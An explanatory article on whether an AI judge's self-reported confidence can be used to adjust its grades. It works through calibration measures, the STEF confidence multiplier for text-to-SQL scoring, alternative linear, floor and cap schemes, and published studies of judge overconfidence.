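# Using an AI judge's stated confidence to adjust its scores: multipliers, thresholds and penalties for uncertain grades

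## What is a judge's stated confidence, and how can it be checked?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of another system or the work of a student. It reads a question, an answer and marking instructions, then writes a grade, called its *verdict*. Many judges also give a number or word for how sure they are of each verdict. This is the judge's *stated confidence*, also called "self-reported" or "verbalised" confidence.

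Some scoring systems use the judge's stated confidence to adjust the grade. They take the score that the verdict alone would earn, the *base score*, and multiply it by a *confidence multiplier*, a factor between 0 and 1 that is smaller when the judge is less sure. Arif and Singh (2026), in *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems*, do this for database queries in a framework named STEF. The idea is that an uncertain grade should count for less than a confident one. Whether this works depends on whether the stated confidence carries any information about the judge's mistakes, which can be measured.

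*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) mentions two uses of AI judges that have large consequences: supplying the reward that steers a model's training, and ranking models before a company decides which to deploy. In medicine, AI judges are still used mostly for evaluation alone. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies with an AI judge. In 37 of them the judge only evaluated or benchmarked, in nine it was one part of a system of several models, and in three its scores were used in training.

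The verdict comes in several forms. In 42 of those 49 studies, the judge looked at one output at a time and gave it a category or a rubric score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints in full a typical template for this, in which the judge gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Other judges see two outputs and choose between them. Radharapu and colleagues used three versions of that choice: a bare preference, a separate score for each output with the higher one winning, and a five-step scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better".

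The meaning of a judge's confidence depends on the form of its verdict. For a category or a choice, 0.8 naturally means an 80% chance that a human grader would agree. Confidence in a score of 7 out of 10 is harder to define, because a judge could be quite sure that an essay is decent but quite unsure whether it is a 7. Somebody has to decide how close to the human score counts as right before the confidence can be interpreted.

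### Asking for the number

Usually the judge states its confidence in the same reply as the verdict. Here is an invented prompt for a database query:

```
Question: What were total sales in Brazil in 2024?
Query:    SELECT SUM(sales) FROM orders WHERE country = 'Brazil'

Grade the query "correct", "partly correct" or "incorrect".
Then state how sure you are of your grade, from 0 to 1.
Reply in JSON with the fields verdict, confidence and reason.
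```

And a possible reply:

```
{"verdict": "partly correct",
 "confidence": 0.9,
 "reason": "The query filters on Brazil but not on 2024."}
```

Real set-ups differ mainly in the scale. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, ask for a probability between 0 and 1. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asks for True or False and a number from 0 to 100. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, ask for a whole number *c* from 1 to 10 and rescale it as (*c* − 1)/9. This turns a 9 into 0.89, which is harmless, but it turns a 5 into 0.44. On a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence below 0.5 makes little sense, because a judge that thinks the opposite verdict is more likely should have given that one.

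Stated confidence is text the model writes, separate from the probabilities it assigns internally to each word. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that either signal can be reliable when the other is not. However, outside users can often see only the stated confidence. Hsiao notes that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned word probabilities, and that Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.1 Pro.

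Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues give a clean definition of what the number ought to mean. Let *x* be an item to grade, *M*(*x*) the judge's verdict and *T*(*x*) the *human label*, a person's grade of the same item. The confidence *C*(*x*) should then estimate

$$P(M(x) = T(x) \mid x)$$

A judge's stated confidence is the probability that its verdict is correct, and doesn't directly measure how good the answer is. If the verdict is yes or no, one can convert this confidence into the chance that the answer is correct, as Cong and colleagues do. That chance is *s* if the judge marks the answer correct with confidence *s*, and 1 − *s* if it marks the answer incorrect with the same confidence. A program that used this chance in place of the judge's confidence would treat the most confident failing grades as the most doubtful.

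### Doubtful grades, middling grades and hedged answers

In the reply above, the judge noticed the missing year and is 90% sure of its grade for a half-right query. Suppose instead that the query did filter on 2024, and that the judge graded it "correct" with a confidence of 0.55 because it could not tell whether the sales column holds gross or net figures. The grade would then be high, but the judge's confidence in it would be low. Or suppose that the system that wrote the query had added a comment, "I may have the wrong table here". That comment expresses the doubt of the system under test, and the judge may still be entirely sure that the query is right.

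Grading scales often mix the judge's doubt with the quality of the answer. In one scheme from *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025), a judge's "correct" is worth 1, "incorrect" 0, and "I am not sure" 0.5. Most people would also give a half-right answer 0.5, so someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the judge was unsure or the answer was half right. The verdict labels in STEF include "Likely Correct" and "Potentially Incorrect", which combine doubt with quality even though a separate number already records confidence. The judge prompt in *Asking Back* (2026) includes an instruction to return "no" when uncertain, which makes an uncertain verdict look the same as a failing one.

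Some grading schemes use more distinct labels. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a grading prompt with one label for partial answers and another for answers that never attempt the question. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, uses "not attempted" for answers that avoid committing themselves and "unknown" for cases where the grader cannot determine whether the answer matches the reference. Its developers report that adding "unknown" made the grader more accurate.

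Hedging in the answer should not affect a verdict about correctness. The grading prompt in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) follows this rule. It counts an answer as correct if it contains the right fact and nothing false, even if it hedges, and a wrong answer as wrong even if it hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment that added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. On GPT-4 answers that people had marked correct, the accuracy of the small model Llama-3-8B as a judge fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. The larger Llama-3-70B lost only three percentage points, and human graders judged the answers by their correctness. These are old models, but a later test with graded job interviews, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), found the same bias, with average scores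 of 2.610 for hedged answers and 3.276 for confident ones. If a hedge in the answer also lowers the judge's own confidence, a multiplier would lower the hedged answer's score a second time.

A "confidence" field in a judge's output may record another model's confidence. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, the judge fills this field with the confidence that the answering model reported, or with 100 if it reported none. Using the field to discount the judge's grades would adjust them for the answering model's uncertainty rather than the judge's.

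### Calibration and discrimination

Checking a judge's stated confidence requires items with human labels. Each verdict counts as right if it matches the label.

*Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. A judge is well calibrated if the grades it gives with 0.8 confidence are right 80% of the time, those with 0.6 confidence are right 60% of the time, and so on. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right grades from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. A judge can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

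The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the grades into bands of confidence (ten equal bands is common), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, with larger bands counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of grades in band *b* and *N* the total. Zero is best. The *Brier score* does without bands. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and the outcome *z<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

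$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination push it up. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong verdict at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin flip. Ties need a rule. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) gives equal confidences their average rank, which amounts to counting a tie as half a win:

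$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

If a judge grades ten items with a stated confidence of 0.9 each time and gets seven right, all ten grades fall in one band, with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, so the ECE is 0.20. Each right verdict adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 2.50 and a score of 0.25 when averaged over ten items. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong verdict are tied on confidence, so AUROC is 0.5.

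If the judge instead states a confidence of 0.7 every time, with the same verdicts, the ECE drops to 0 and the Brier score to 0.21, while AUROC stays at 0.5. This judge meets the definition of perfect calibration, but its confidence does not help find the three bad grades. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has zero ECE.

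A third judge gives the same verdicts, with a stated confidence of 0.95 on the seven right ones and 0.90 on the three wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.92 would flag all three errors.

| Confidence on right / wrong verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.235 or 0.305 | 0.245 | 1 |

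The last row gives two ECE values because the result depends on the choice of bands. If 0.90 and 0.95 share a band, ECE is 0.235; if a boundary falls between them, it is 0.305. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity among the main weaknesses of ECE. For a judge with constant confidence *c* and accuracy *a*, the Brier score is (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). With 70% accuracy the second term is 0.21, so that is the best score any constant confidence can achieve. To score lower, a judge has to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

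Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as the less useful measure for deployment because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That seems at best half right for adjusting grades. If a judge always stated a confidence of 0.7, a multiplier based on it would shrink every score by the same factor and leave the order of the items unchanged. Mapping stated confidence onto observed accuracy can often repair poor calibration afterwards, but no remapping can separate grades that all came with the same confidence.

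These figures depend on the test items as well as the judge. The judge that always states 0.9 has an ECE of 0.20 on items where it is right 70% of the time, but an ECE of 0 on an easier set where it is right 90% of the time. Radharapu and colleagues saw this effect make overconfidence look like good calibration on an easy benchmark. Ten grades are also far too few to check calibration, since a judge whose 0.9 was perfectly calibrated would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time. Users can't look up a judge's calibration in its documentation either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed nine recent technical reports and model cards, including those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none reported it.

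Human labels are also an imperfect check, because experts disagree with each other. In one medical benchmark that Li and colleagues cite, a panel of AI judges agreed with clinicians at 0.47 on a standard agreement scale, while the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. On items like these, low confidence may accurately reflect disagreement among experts. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates uncertainty caused by expert disagreement from uncertainty caused by the judge's own ignorance, because further labelling can reduce only the second kind. A single stated confidence number does not distinguish between the two.

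### Which way the grade is wrong

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC treat all wrong verdicts alike, but people who act on grades usually care which kind of error occurred. A *false positive* is a bad output that receives a passing score, and a *false negative* is a good output that receives a failing one. Every number in the table would be the same whether the three wrong verdicts in the example were all broken queries that passed or all sound queries that failed. Arif and Singh defend their penalty by arguing that false positives do more damage. Testing a claim like that requires setting a pass mark and counting the two errors separately.

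### What the number is for

A confidence number has at least five uses:

- Lower the score, with a confidence multiplier.
- Keep the score but give it less weight in an average or in training. This is not the same operation. If two queries both earn 100 and the judge doubts one of them, halving the doubtful score brings the average down to 75, while halving its weight leaves the average at 100.
- Sort the grade into a *reliability tier*, a band of confidence (high, moderate or low) whose grades all get the same treatment. The values where treatment changes are *thresholds*.
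- Send the doubtful grade to a person or a stronger judge, which is *escalation*. The share of items that a system still grades automatically is its *coverage*.
- Report the confidence beside the score and change nothing. *Asking Back* goes a step further in caution: its judge's confidence goes into the log, and no published figure depends on it, because its authors consider such numbers poorly calibrated.

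Escalation can work even when the judge's confidence numbers are badly inflated, as in the last row of the table, provided that the threshold separates the right verdicts from the wrong ones. A multiplier with fixed thresholds needs more accurate numbers, because a judge whose confidence never goes below 0.9 will never trigger a penalty that applies only at 0.8 or below.

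## How does a confidence multiplier change a score?

Arif and Singh publish STEF's formula, thresholds and scoring code, so readers can work through its multiplier by hand. They built STEF to monitor *text-to-SQL* systems, which turn everyday-language questions into queries in SQL, the standard database language. A company that runs such a system rarely has a correct query to compare each new one with, so the judge receives only the user's question, a reworded version that the system under test produced, the query, and a list of company rules, such as that "region" refers to a column called RegionName. The judge doesn't run the query and is instructed to assume that all table and column names exist. A query that uses a nonexistent column could therefore earn full marks at full confidence, and a confidence multiplier wouldn't lower its score.

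### The formula

The judge lists what the question asks for and what the query does, then compares the two. Only the comparison of *filters*, the conditions that decide which rows count, such as `country = 'Brazil'`, earns points directly. A query earns 5 points if it applies exactly the filters the question requires, 4 if it applies them all but adds extra ones, 3 if it misses some or gets them wrong, and 0 if it applies none.

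The query earns up to five more points for the judge's overall verdict: 5 for "Correct", 3 for "Likely Correct", 2 for "Potentially Incorrect" and 0 for "Incorrect". A query that lost a point for extra filters gets it back if those filters are on the company's list of harmless defaults, such as a filter that hides deleted records. The sum is the base score *B*, which runs from 0 to 10.

Finally, the judge states its confidence *c* in the verdict, and a step function *m* turns this into the multiplier:

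$$\text{score} = 10 \times B \times m(c), \qquad m(c) = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if } c \ge 0.85 \\ 0.8 & \text{if } 0.65 \le c < 0.85 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } c < 0.65 \end{cases}$$

The paper's scoring code leaves out the leniency point, so a flawless query with one harmless extra filter scores 100 under the formula but 90 under the code.

Arif and Singh use the multiplier to make the judge's doubt part of the score, so that only a confident judge can award a high one. The multiplier also sorts the grades into three reliability tiers, which a company can use to decide which grades a person should review first. They set the two thresholds by comparison with developers' labels. They chose multipliers of 0.8 and 0.5 to give a noticeable cut and a strong one, because they consider false positives worse than false negatives.

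The same three values appear in Intercom's *RICE*, a formula for ranking software projects. A product manager multiplies a project's estimated benefit by 100%, 80% or 50%, for high, medium or low confidence in the estimates. Arif and Singh don't cite it, and the match may be a coincidence. The discount is easier to justify in project planning, where weak evidence of a benefit is a good reason to rank a project lower. When the evidence for a grade is weak, the query may be better or worse than the grade suggests.

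### Worked scores

For the earlier question about total sales in Brazil in 2024, the query that filters on Brazil but omits the year gets 3 points for filters. If the judge labels it "Potentially Incorrect" with a confidence of 0.9, its base score is 5 and its final score is 50. The query with both filters, which the judge labeled "Correct" with a confidence of 0.55 because of uncertainty about gross and net sales, has a base score of 10. The multiplier halves this, so its final score is also 50.

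The table gives the final score for some typical combinations.

| Filters | Verdict | *B* | *c* ≥ 0.85 | 0.65 ≤ *c* < 0.85 | *c* < 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applied | Correct | 10 | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| All applied, unwanted extras | Correct | 9 | 90 | 72 | 45 |
| All applied | Likely Correct | 8 | 80 | 64 | 40 |
| Some missing | Potentially Incorrect | 5 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| All applied | Incorrect | 5 | 50 | 40 | 25 |
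| None applied | Potentially Incorrect | 2 | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| None applied | Incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect query scores 100 at a confidence of 0.85, 80 at 0.84 and 50 at 0.64. Between the thresholds, confidence makes no difference, so 0.84 and 0.65 both give 80. Arif and Singh describe the penalty as proportional to the judge's uncertainty, which is true only in the loose sense that lower tiers lose more.

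The "Incorrect" row is the most troubling. Suppose a query has all the right filters but adds up the wrong column. It scores 50 if the judge is sure it is wrong, but only 25 if the judge is unsure. A query should be more likely to be right when the judge doubts its failing verdict. With a yes-or-no verdict, the chance that it is right would be 5% after a "no" at 0.95 confidence and 40% after a "no" at 0.6. STEF therefore gives the lower score to the query that is more likely to be right. Multiplying by confidence can only pull a score towards zero, so this problem would remain even if the judge's confidence were perfectly calibrated.

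The judge's stated confidence is about the verdict, but the multiplier also reduces the filter points, which the judge may not doubt. In the example of gross and net sales, the filters on Brazil and 2024 are plainly right, yet the query loses half of its five filter points along with half of its verdict points. If the formula discounted only the verdict points, the score would be 75 instead of 50.

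A judge's doubt can lower a score twice, once through the verdict and once through the stated confidence. Suppose a query has all its filters in place, and the judge leans towards "correct" but has reservations. The query scores 80 if the judge writes "Correct" with a confidence of 0.7 or "Likely Correct" with a confidence of 0.9, but 64 if it writes "Likely Correct" with a confidence of 0.7. The printed prompt and the scoring rules don't specify which of these to choose, so part of the score depends on how a particular model tends to express doubt.

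### From the score to an action

Arif and Singh suggest what to do with each range of scores:

| Final score | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | Excellent | None |
| 75 to below 90 | Good | Watch for patterns, low-priority review |
| 50 to below 75 | Marginal | Escalate to a person and investigate |
| Below 50 | Poor | Flag for immediate review |

The formula can produce only 22 different scores, and just one, 80, falls in the "Good" range. A score of 80 can come from a perfect query with a moderately confident judge or a "Likely Correct" query with a very confident one.

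At low confidence, every query with less than a perfect base score lands in "Poor". If the judge calls a query "Correct" but is unsure, and the query has one unwanted extra filter, it scores 45 and goes to immediate review. The query that adds up the wrong column, which the judge is sure is wrong, scores 50 and counts as "Marginal". This order makes some sense for a review queue, since a person's time is better spent on grades that might change, but it ranks the worse query above the better one.

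The multiplier's two purposes therefore conflict. The judge's stated confidence is enough on its own to sort grades into tiers. After the multiplication, someone who sees a score of 50 can't tell whether to fix the query or check the grade. Arif and Singh want a score that users can break down into its parts, which would require a company to store the filter status, the verdict and the confidence alongside the score.

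### The reported results

The results section of the paper consists of one table with figures for three text-to-SQL systems:

| System | Mean score | 90th percentile | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-A | 87.4 | 96.2 | 98.7% |
| Agent-B | 82.1 | 93.5 | 97.2% |
| Agent-C | 91.3 | 98.1 | 99.1% |

Arif and Singh don't define coverage here or give the number of queries or the judge model's name. They don't compare scores with and without the multiplier, and they report no false-positive rate, although they use false positives to justify the penalty. They describe the confidence as calibrated but report no calibration error.

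The averages don't show how often the multiplier lowered a score. A penalised query can score at most 80, so an average of 91.3 means that the judge was less than highly confident on between 0 and 43.5% of Agent-C's queries. For Agent-B, which averaged 82.1, the range is 0 to 89.5%. Agent-B may have averaged 5.3 points less than Agent-A because its queries were worse, or because the judge was less confident in grading them.

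The 90th percentiles, such as 96.2, are stranger because no single query can score between 90 and 100. The base score moves in whole points, and any penalty brings the result down to 80 or below. Interpolating between a query with 90 and one with 100 doesn't explain the figures either, because the usual method divides the gap into tenths and so gives a whole number. The figures could be percentiles of daily averages, or come from another version of the formula. Arif and Singh offer no explanation, and until they do, the table is weak evidence even that the published formula produced the scores.

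*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audits such a score in a production system that also scores its answers without a correct answer to compare them with. The system combines several checks into a score between 0 and 1. It shows answers that score at least 0.80, adds a warning to those between 0.60 and 0.80, and withholds those below 0.60. Its designers set the weights and thresholds by judgement, as STEF's designers did with their multiplier values.

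Venkat and Anjali ran the system on 1,534 questions from a public benchmark, with labels from a model that could see the reference answers. The score separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly (AUROC 0.624). The system withheld 35.7% of its correct answers on this benchmark and 49.0% on another. These results don't measure STEF, which uses different checks, but they show that a sensible-looking design can fail badly in ways that average scores would not reveal.

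### Linear multipliers, floors and caps

The simplest alternative to steps is a linear multiplier, which multiplies the base score by the stated confidence. A perfect query scores 85 at a confidence of 0.85 and 84 at 0.84. Adding a floor, or minimum multiplier, limits how much a judge's doubt can lower the score. The table compares the options for a perfect query.

| Stated confidence | STEF | Linear | Linear with a floor of 0.7 |
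|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| 0.84 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.64 | 50 | 64 | 70 |
| 0.40 | 50 | 40 | 70 |

STEF reduces scores less than the linear rule at confidences of 0.95 and 0.70, and more at 0.84 and 0.64. It never cuts a score by more than half, even when the judge's confidence is zero.

A linear multiplier has a natural interpretation in one case. Suppose that a right answer is worth 100 and a wrong one 0, and that the judge is well calibrated. After a verdict of "correct" with confidence *c*, the expected value of the answer is

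$$100 \times c + 0 \times (1 - c) = 100c$$

The linear rule multiplies the base score by the judge's confidence, *c*. Suppose a correct answer scores 100, an incorrect one scores 0, and *c* is the probability that the verdict is right. After a verdict of "correct", the expected score is 100*c*, which matches the linear rule. After a verdict of "incorrect", the expected score is 100(1 − *c*), but the linear rule gives zero whatever the confidence. The rule can therefore be justified as an expected score for passing grades, but not for failing ones.

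Linear multipliers handle small fluctuations in confidence better than thresholds do. Arif and Singh offer their multiplier partly as a remedy for judges that grade the same query differently from one call to the next, but near a threshold it makes scores vary more. If a judge calls a perfect query "Correct" twice, with a confidence of 0.85 on one call and 0.80 on the next, STEF's score drops by 20 points and a linear score by 5. How often this happens depends on where the judge's confidence values tend to fall. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score transcripts of company earnings calls and state their confidence, and found the confidence values tightly clustered. A threshold in the middle of such a cluster would separate grades with nearly the same confidence.

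In practice the linear rule moves in steps too, because models state only a few distinct levels of confidence. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, asked nine models yes-or-no questions from three datasets and found between 1 and 13 distinct levels, depending on the model and dataset. These models were answering questions, not grading, but judges look similar. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a judge's scores for 10,705 answers took only 13 distinct values, and almost all of the answers got the same one. If a judge only ever states 0.95 or 0.85, a linear multiplier takes 5 or 15 points off every perfect query, while STEF takes off none.

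The data from Sun and colleagues also suggest that a low floor would have little effect. Their models stated a confidence of at least 0.5 on more than 97% of the examples, so a floor of 0.5 would rarely change a linear multiplier. The floor has to be higher to matter, which is why the table uses 0.7. Judges with more verdicts to choose from might go below 0.5 more often, because with four options, even the one a judge rates most likely can have a probability below 0.5.

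A published example of a linear multiplier is in Ding (2026), in *AdaRubric*, a framework for grading AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. The judge gives each step a score from 1 to 5 on each of several criteria, along with a confidence between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies each score *s<sub>k</sub>* by its confidence *c<sub>k</sub>* and then averages over the steps. With equal weights for all *K* steps, this is

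$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k c_k$$

Ding justifies the method with a proof about a different formula, which divides by the total confidence instead of the number of steps. That formula gives the most precise average if doubtful scores are noisier in a particular way. If three steps each score 4, with confidences of 1, 1 and 0.25, the formula in the proof gives 9/2.25 = 4, while the formula used for the actual scores gives 9/3 = 3. The proof supports giving doubtful scores less weight, but not lowering them. Under the formula actually used, an agent that scored 4 on every step would end up with 0.8, below the lowest grade on the scale, if the judge's confidence were 0.2 each time.

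Ding reports the comparison that is missing for STEF, between scores with and without the confidence values. On a benchmark of web tasks, adding the values raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.72 to 0.75, and the success rate of agents trained on the scores from 24.0% to 25.2%. These gains are small, and they may not come from the judge's uncertainty about its grades. Ding's judge is supposed to state low confidence when a step has little to do with the criterion, for example when the agent stops to think and the criterion is correct use of tools. The confidence value therefore partly measures relevance, and giving irrelevant steps less weight could help even if the judge could not identify which of its grades were wrong.

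The system that Venkat and Anjali audited uses caps instead of multipliers. If there is too little evidence to assess an answer, its score can't exceed 0.79, just below the level needed to show it without a warning. A serious failure, such as a query that names a missing table, caps the score at 0.59. Failed checks and thin evidence trigger these caps, but low stated confidence could too. A cap avoids the problem with failing grades. If STEF capped uncertain grades at 79, an uncertain "Correct" would drop from 100 to 79 and go to low-priority review, while the query with the wrong column would stay at 50 whether the judge was sure or not.

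### Rescaled confidence in ReConcile

The idea of turning stated confidence into a few fixed values is older than STEF. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, used it to settle votes among chatbots. Three models (ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2) answered a question, discussed it for up to three rounds, and then voted. Each vote counted according to the model's stated confidence, after a rescaling that was meant to spread out numbers that were nearly always high:

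| Stated confidence | Weight in ReConcile | Multiplier in STEF |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to below 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 to below 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 from 0.85, otherwise 0.8 |
| Above 0.6 and below 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 from 0.65, otherwise 0.5 |
| 0.6 or less | 0.1 | 0.5 |

ReConcile's scale is much steeper than STEF's at the top. A confidence of 0.95 cuts a model's vote by a fifth and 0.85 cuts it by half, while STEF gives full credit to both. This rescaling can overturn a majority. Suppose one model answers "yes" with a confidence of 1.0, and two answer "no" with 0.85 and 0.75. "No" wins by 1.6 to 1.0 on the raw numbers, but after rescaling it has 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and "yes" wins.

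Steep weights are less risky in a vote than in a score. The result of a vote depends only on the ratios between the weights, so halving all three would not change the winner, and a doubtful vote never lowers the total for the answer it supports. In STEF, halving every score would halve a system's reported accuracy.

Chen and colleagues compared rescaled weights with raw confidence and a simple majority vote, on samples of 100 questions. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, accuracy was 79% with rescaled weights, 78% with raw confidence and 76% with a majority vote. On GSM8K, which has school maths problems, the figures were 85%, 84% and 83%. Rescaling therefore beat raw confidence by one question in 100 on each set, which is less than the standard deviation across repeated runs of the whole method (1.6 points on StrategyQA and 2.2 on GSM8K). Four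 other sets of weights did about as well, with 77% to 79% on StrategyQA and 82% to 84% on GSM8K. In a separate comparison on StrategyQA, taking the most confident model's answer gave 74.7% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for a majority vote.

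## Do judges' confidence statements track whether their grades are right?

In most published tests, judges were right somewhat more often when they stated high confidence, but their stated confidence was higher than their accuracy. A few tests found a strong link between confidence and accuracy, and one test with undergraduate essays found none. The results seem to depend more on the task than on the model.

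### Yes-or-no grades of student answers

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They gave seven open models, ranging in size from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, about 22,700 student answers that humans had already labeled. The answers came from three collections: long answers in chemistry, short answers in general science, and short answers about electrical circuits. For each answer, the model decided whether it met an item on a marking rubric and stated its confidence from 1 to 10.

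They compared stated confidence with two other signals. *Repeated sampling* means asking the judge the same question five times and using the share of votes for the most common verdict. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to the "yes" or "no" it wrote. Stated confidence had the lowest average ECE, at 0.166, compared with 0.229 for repeated sampling and 0.235 for token probability. It also had the lowest ECE on each of the three collections, for both small and large models.

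The table gives averages for the four large models, including the coverage a school could reach while keeping errors to 10% of accepted grades.

| Student answers | Accuracy | ECE, stated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token probability | Coverage, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, long | 74.2% | 0.150 | 0.612 | 0.644 | 3.8% |
| Science, short | 78.3% | 0.121 | 0.639 | 0.657 | 31.0% |
| Circuits, short | 73.5% | 0.156 | 0.635 | 0.618 | 16.6% |

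AUROC values of 0.61 to 0.64 are only slightly better than chance (0.5), and close to what Venkat and Anjali measured for their text-to-SQL score. The three small models did worse, at 0.57 to 0.59. Among the large models, token probability had the higher AUROC on two of the three collections despite its worse calibration, meaning it was better there at separating right grades from wrong ones.

A little of stated confidence's advantage in calibration may come from how Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues rescaled the judges' answers. Their formula gives slightly lower numbers than dividing by ten, which makes an overconfident judge look better calibrated. But the difference is only 0.01 for an answer of 9 and 0.02 for an answer of 8, and stated confidence beat the other signals by more than 0.06, so the rescaling can't explain most of the gap. The rescaling doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only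 on the order of the numbers.

Most of these judges would have earned a better Brier score by stating their own average accuracy every time, provided that someone had first measured it. On the short science answers, the large models were right 78.3% of the time, so a constant confidence of 0.783 would have scored 0.170. Their actual confidence scored 0.183, which is worse. The same holds for the other two collections and for the small models. GPT-OSS-120B was the only large model to beat its own constant, on two of the three collections and by 0.005 at most. The AUROC figures show that the judges' confidence contains some information, but it would be a mistake for a scoring system to treat the raw numbers as accurate probabilities.

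Because the judges' stated confidence only weakly separates right grades from wrong ones, few grades can be automated. If a school tolerated only 5% errors, the best result was from Llama-3.3-70B, which could grade 19.5% of the short science answers automatically. People would still have to grade almost all the chemistry answers, even with a 10% limit.

The judges' confidence was also usually high, with 86% of all stated confidences and token probabilities above 0.8. GPT-OSS-120B had the best calibration of the seven models, with an average ECE of 0.100, but fewer than 1% of its stated confidences were below 0.6. Between 21% and 26% of this model's grades were wrong, but STEF would halve fewer than 1% of its scores for low confidence.

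### Choices between two outputs

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error. Each model picked the better answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 points for Mistral-Nemo.

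Other papers, such as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), treat this result as standard evidence that AI judges are overconfident. The direction of the finding is probably right, but the largest figures are hard to trust because some of the accuracies are oddly far below the 50% that random guessing would give. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20.3% of the pairs, GPT-4.1-nano on 26.9% and Gemini-2.5-Flash on 39.4%.

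Tian and colleagues don't explain how they counted a verdict as right, so part of the overconfidence they measured could come from the counting. They may have shown each pair in both orders and required the judge to pick the correct answer both times. Researchers often use both orders because, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes, swapping the answers can flip a judge's verdict, mostly when the two are close in quality. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random is right on only 25% of the pairs. If it stated a confidence of 50% each time, which is correct for a single guess, it would still have an ECE of 25 points because being counted as right takes two correct guesses. Another possibility is that they counted replies in the wrong format as errors.

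The differences in ECE between the judges also mostly reflect differences in accuracy rather than confidence. If a judge is overconfident in every band, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, 13 of the 14 judges had an average confidence between 82% and 95%, even though their accuracies ranged from 20% to 77%. Someone choosing between two judges therefore can't tell from their average confidence which is better.

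Confidence was more useful within a single judge. GPT-4.1 was right on 63% of all pairs. Tian and colleagues report that it was right on 83% of the pairs where its confidence was within ten points of either end of the scale, which in practice must nearly always mean the top. These made up 38% of all pairs, which implies an accuracy of about 51% on the rest. Llama-3.3-70B showed a similar gap, with 54% at the extremes and 33% elsewhere. Extreme confidence was no help with Mistral-Nemo, which gave it on 89% of pairs and was right on only 20% of those, slightly less than on the others.

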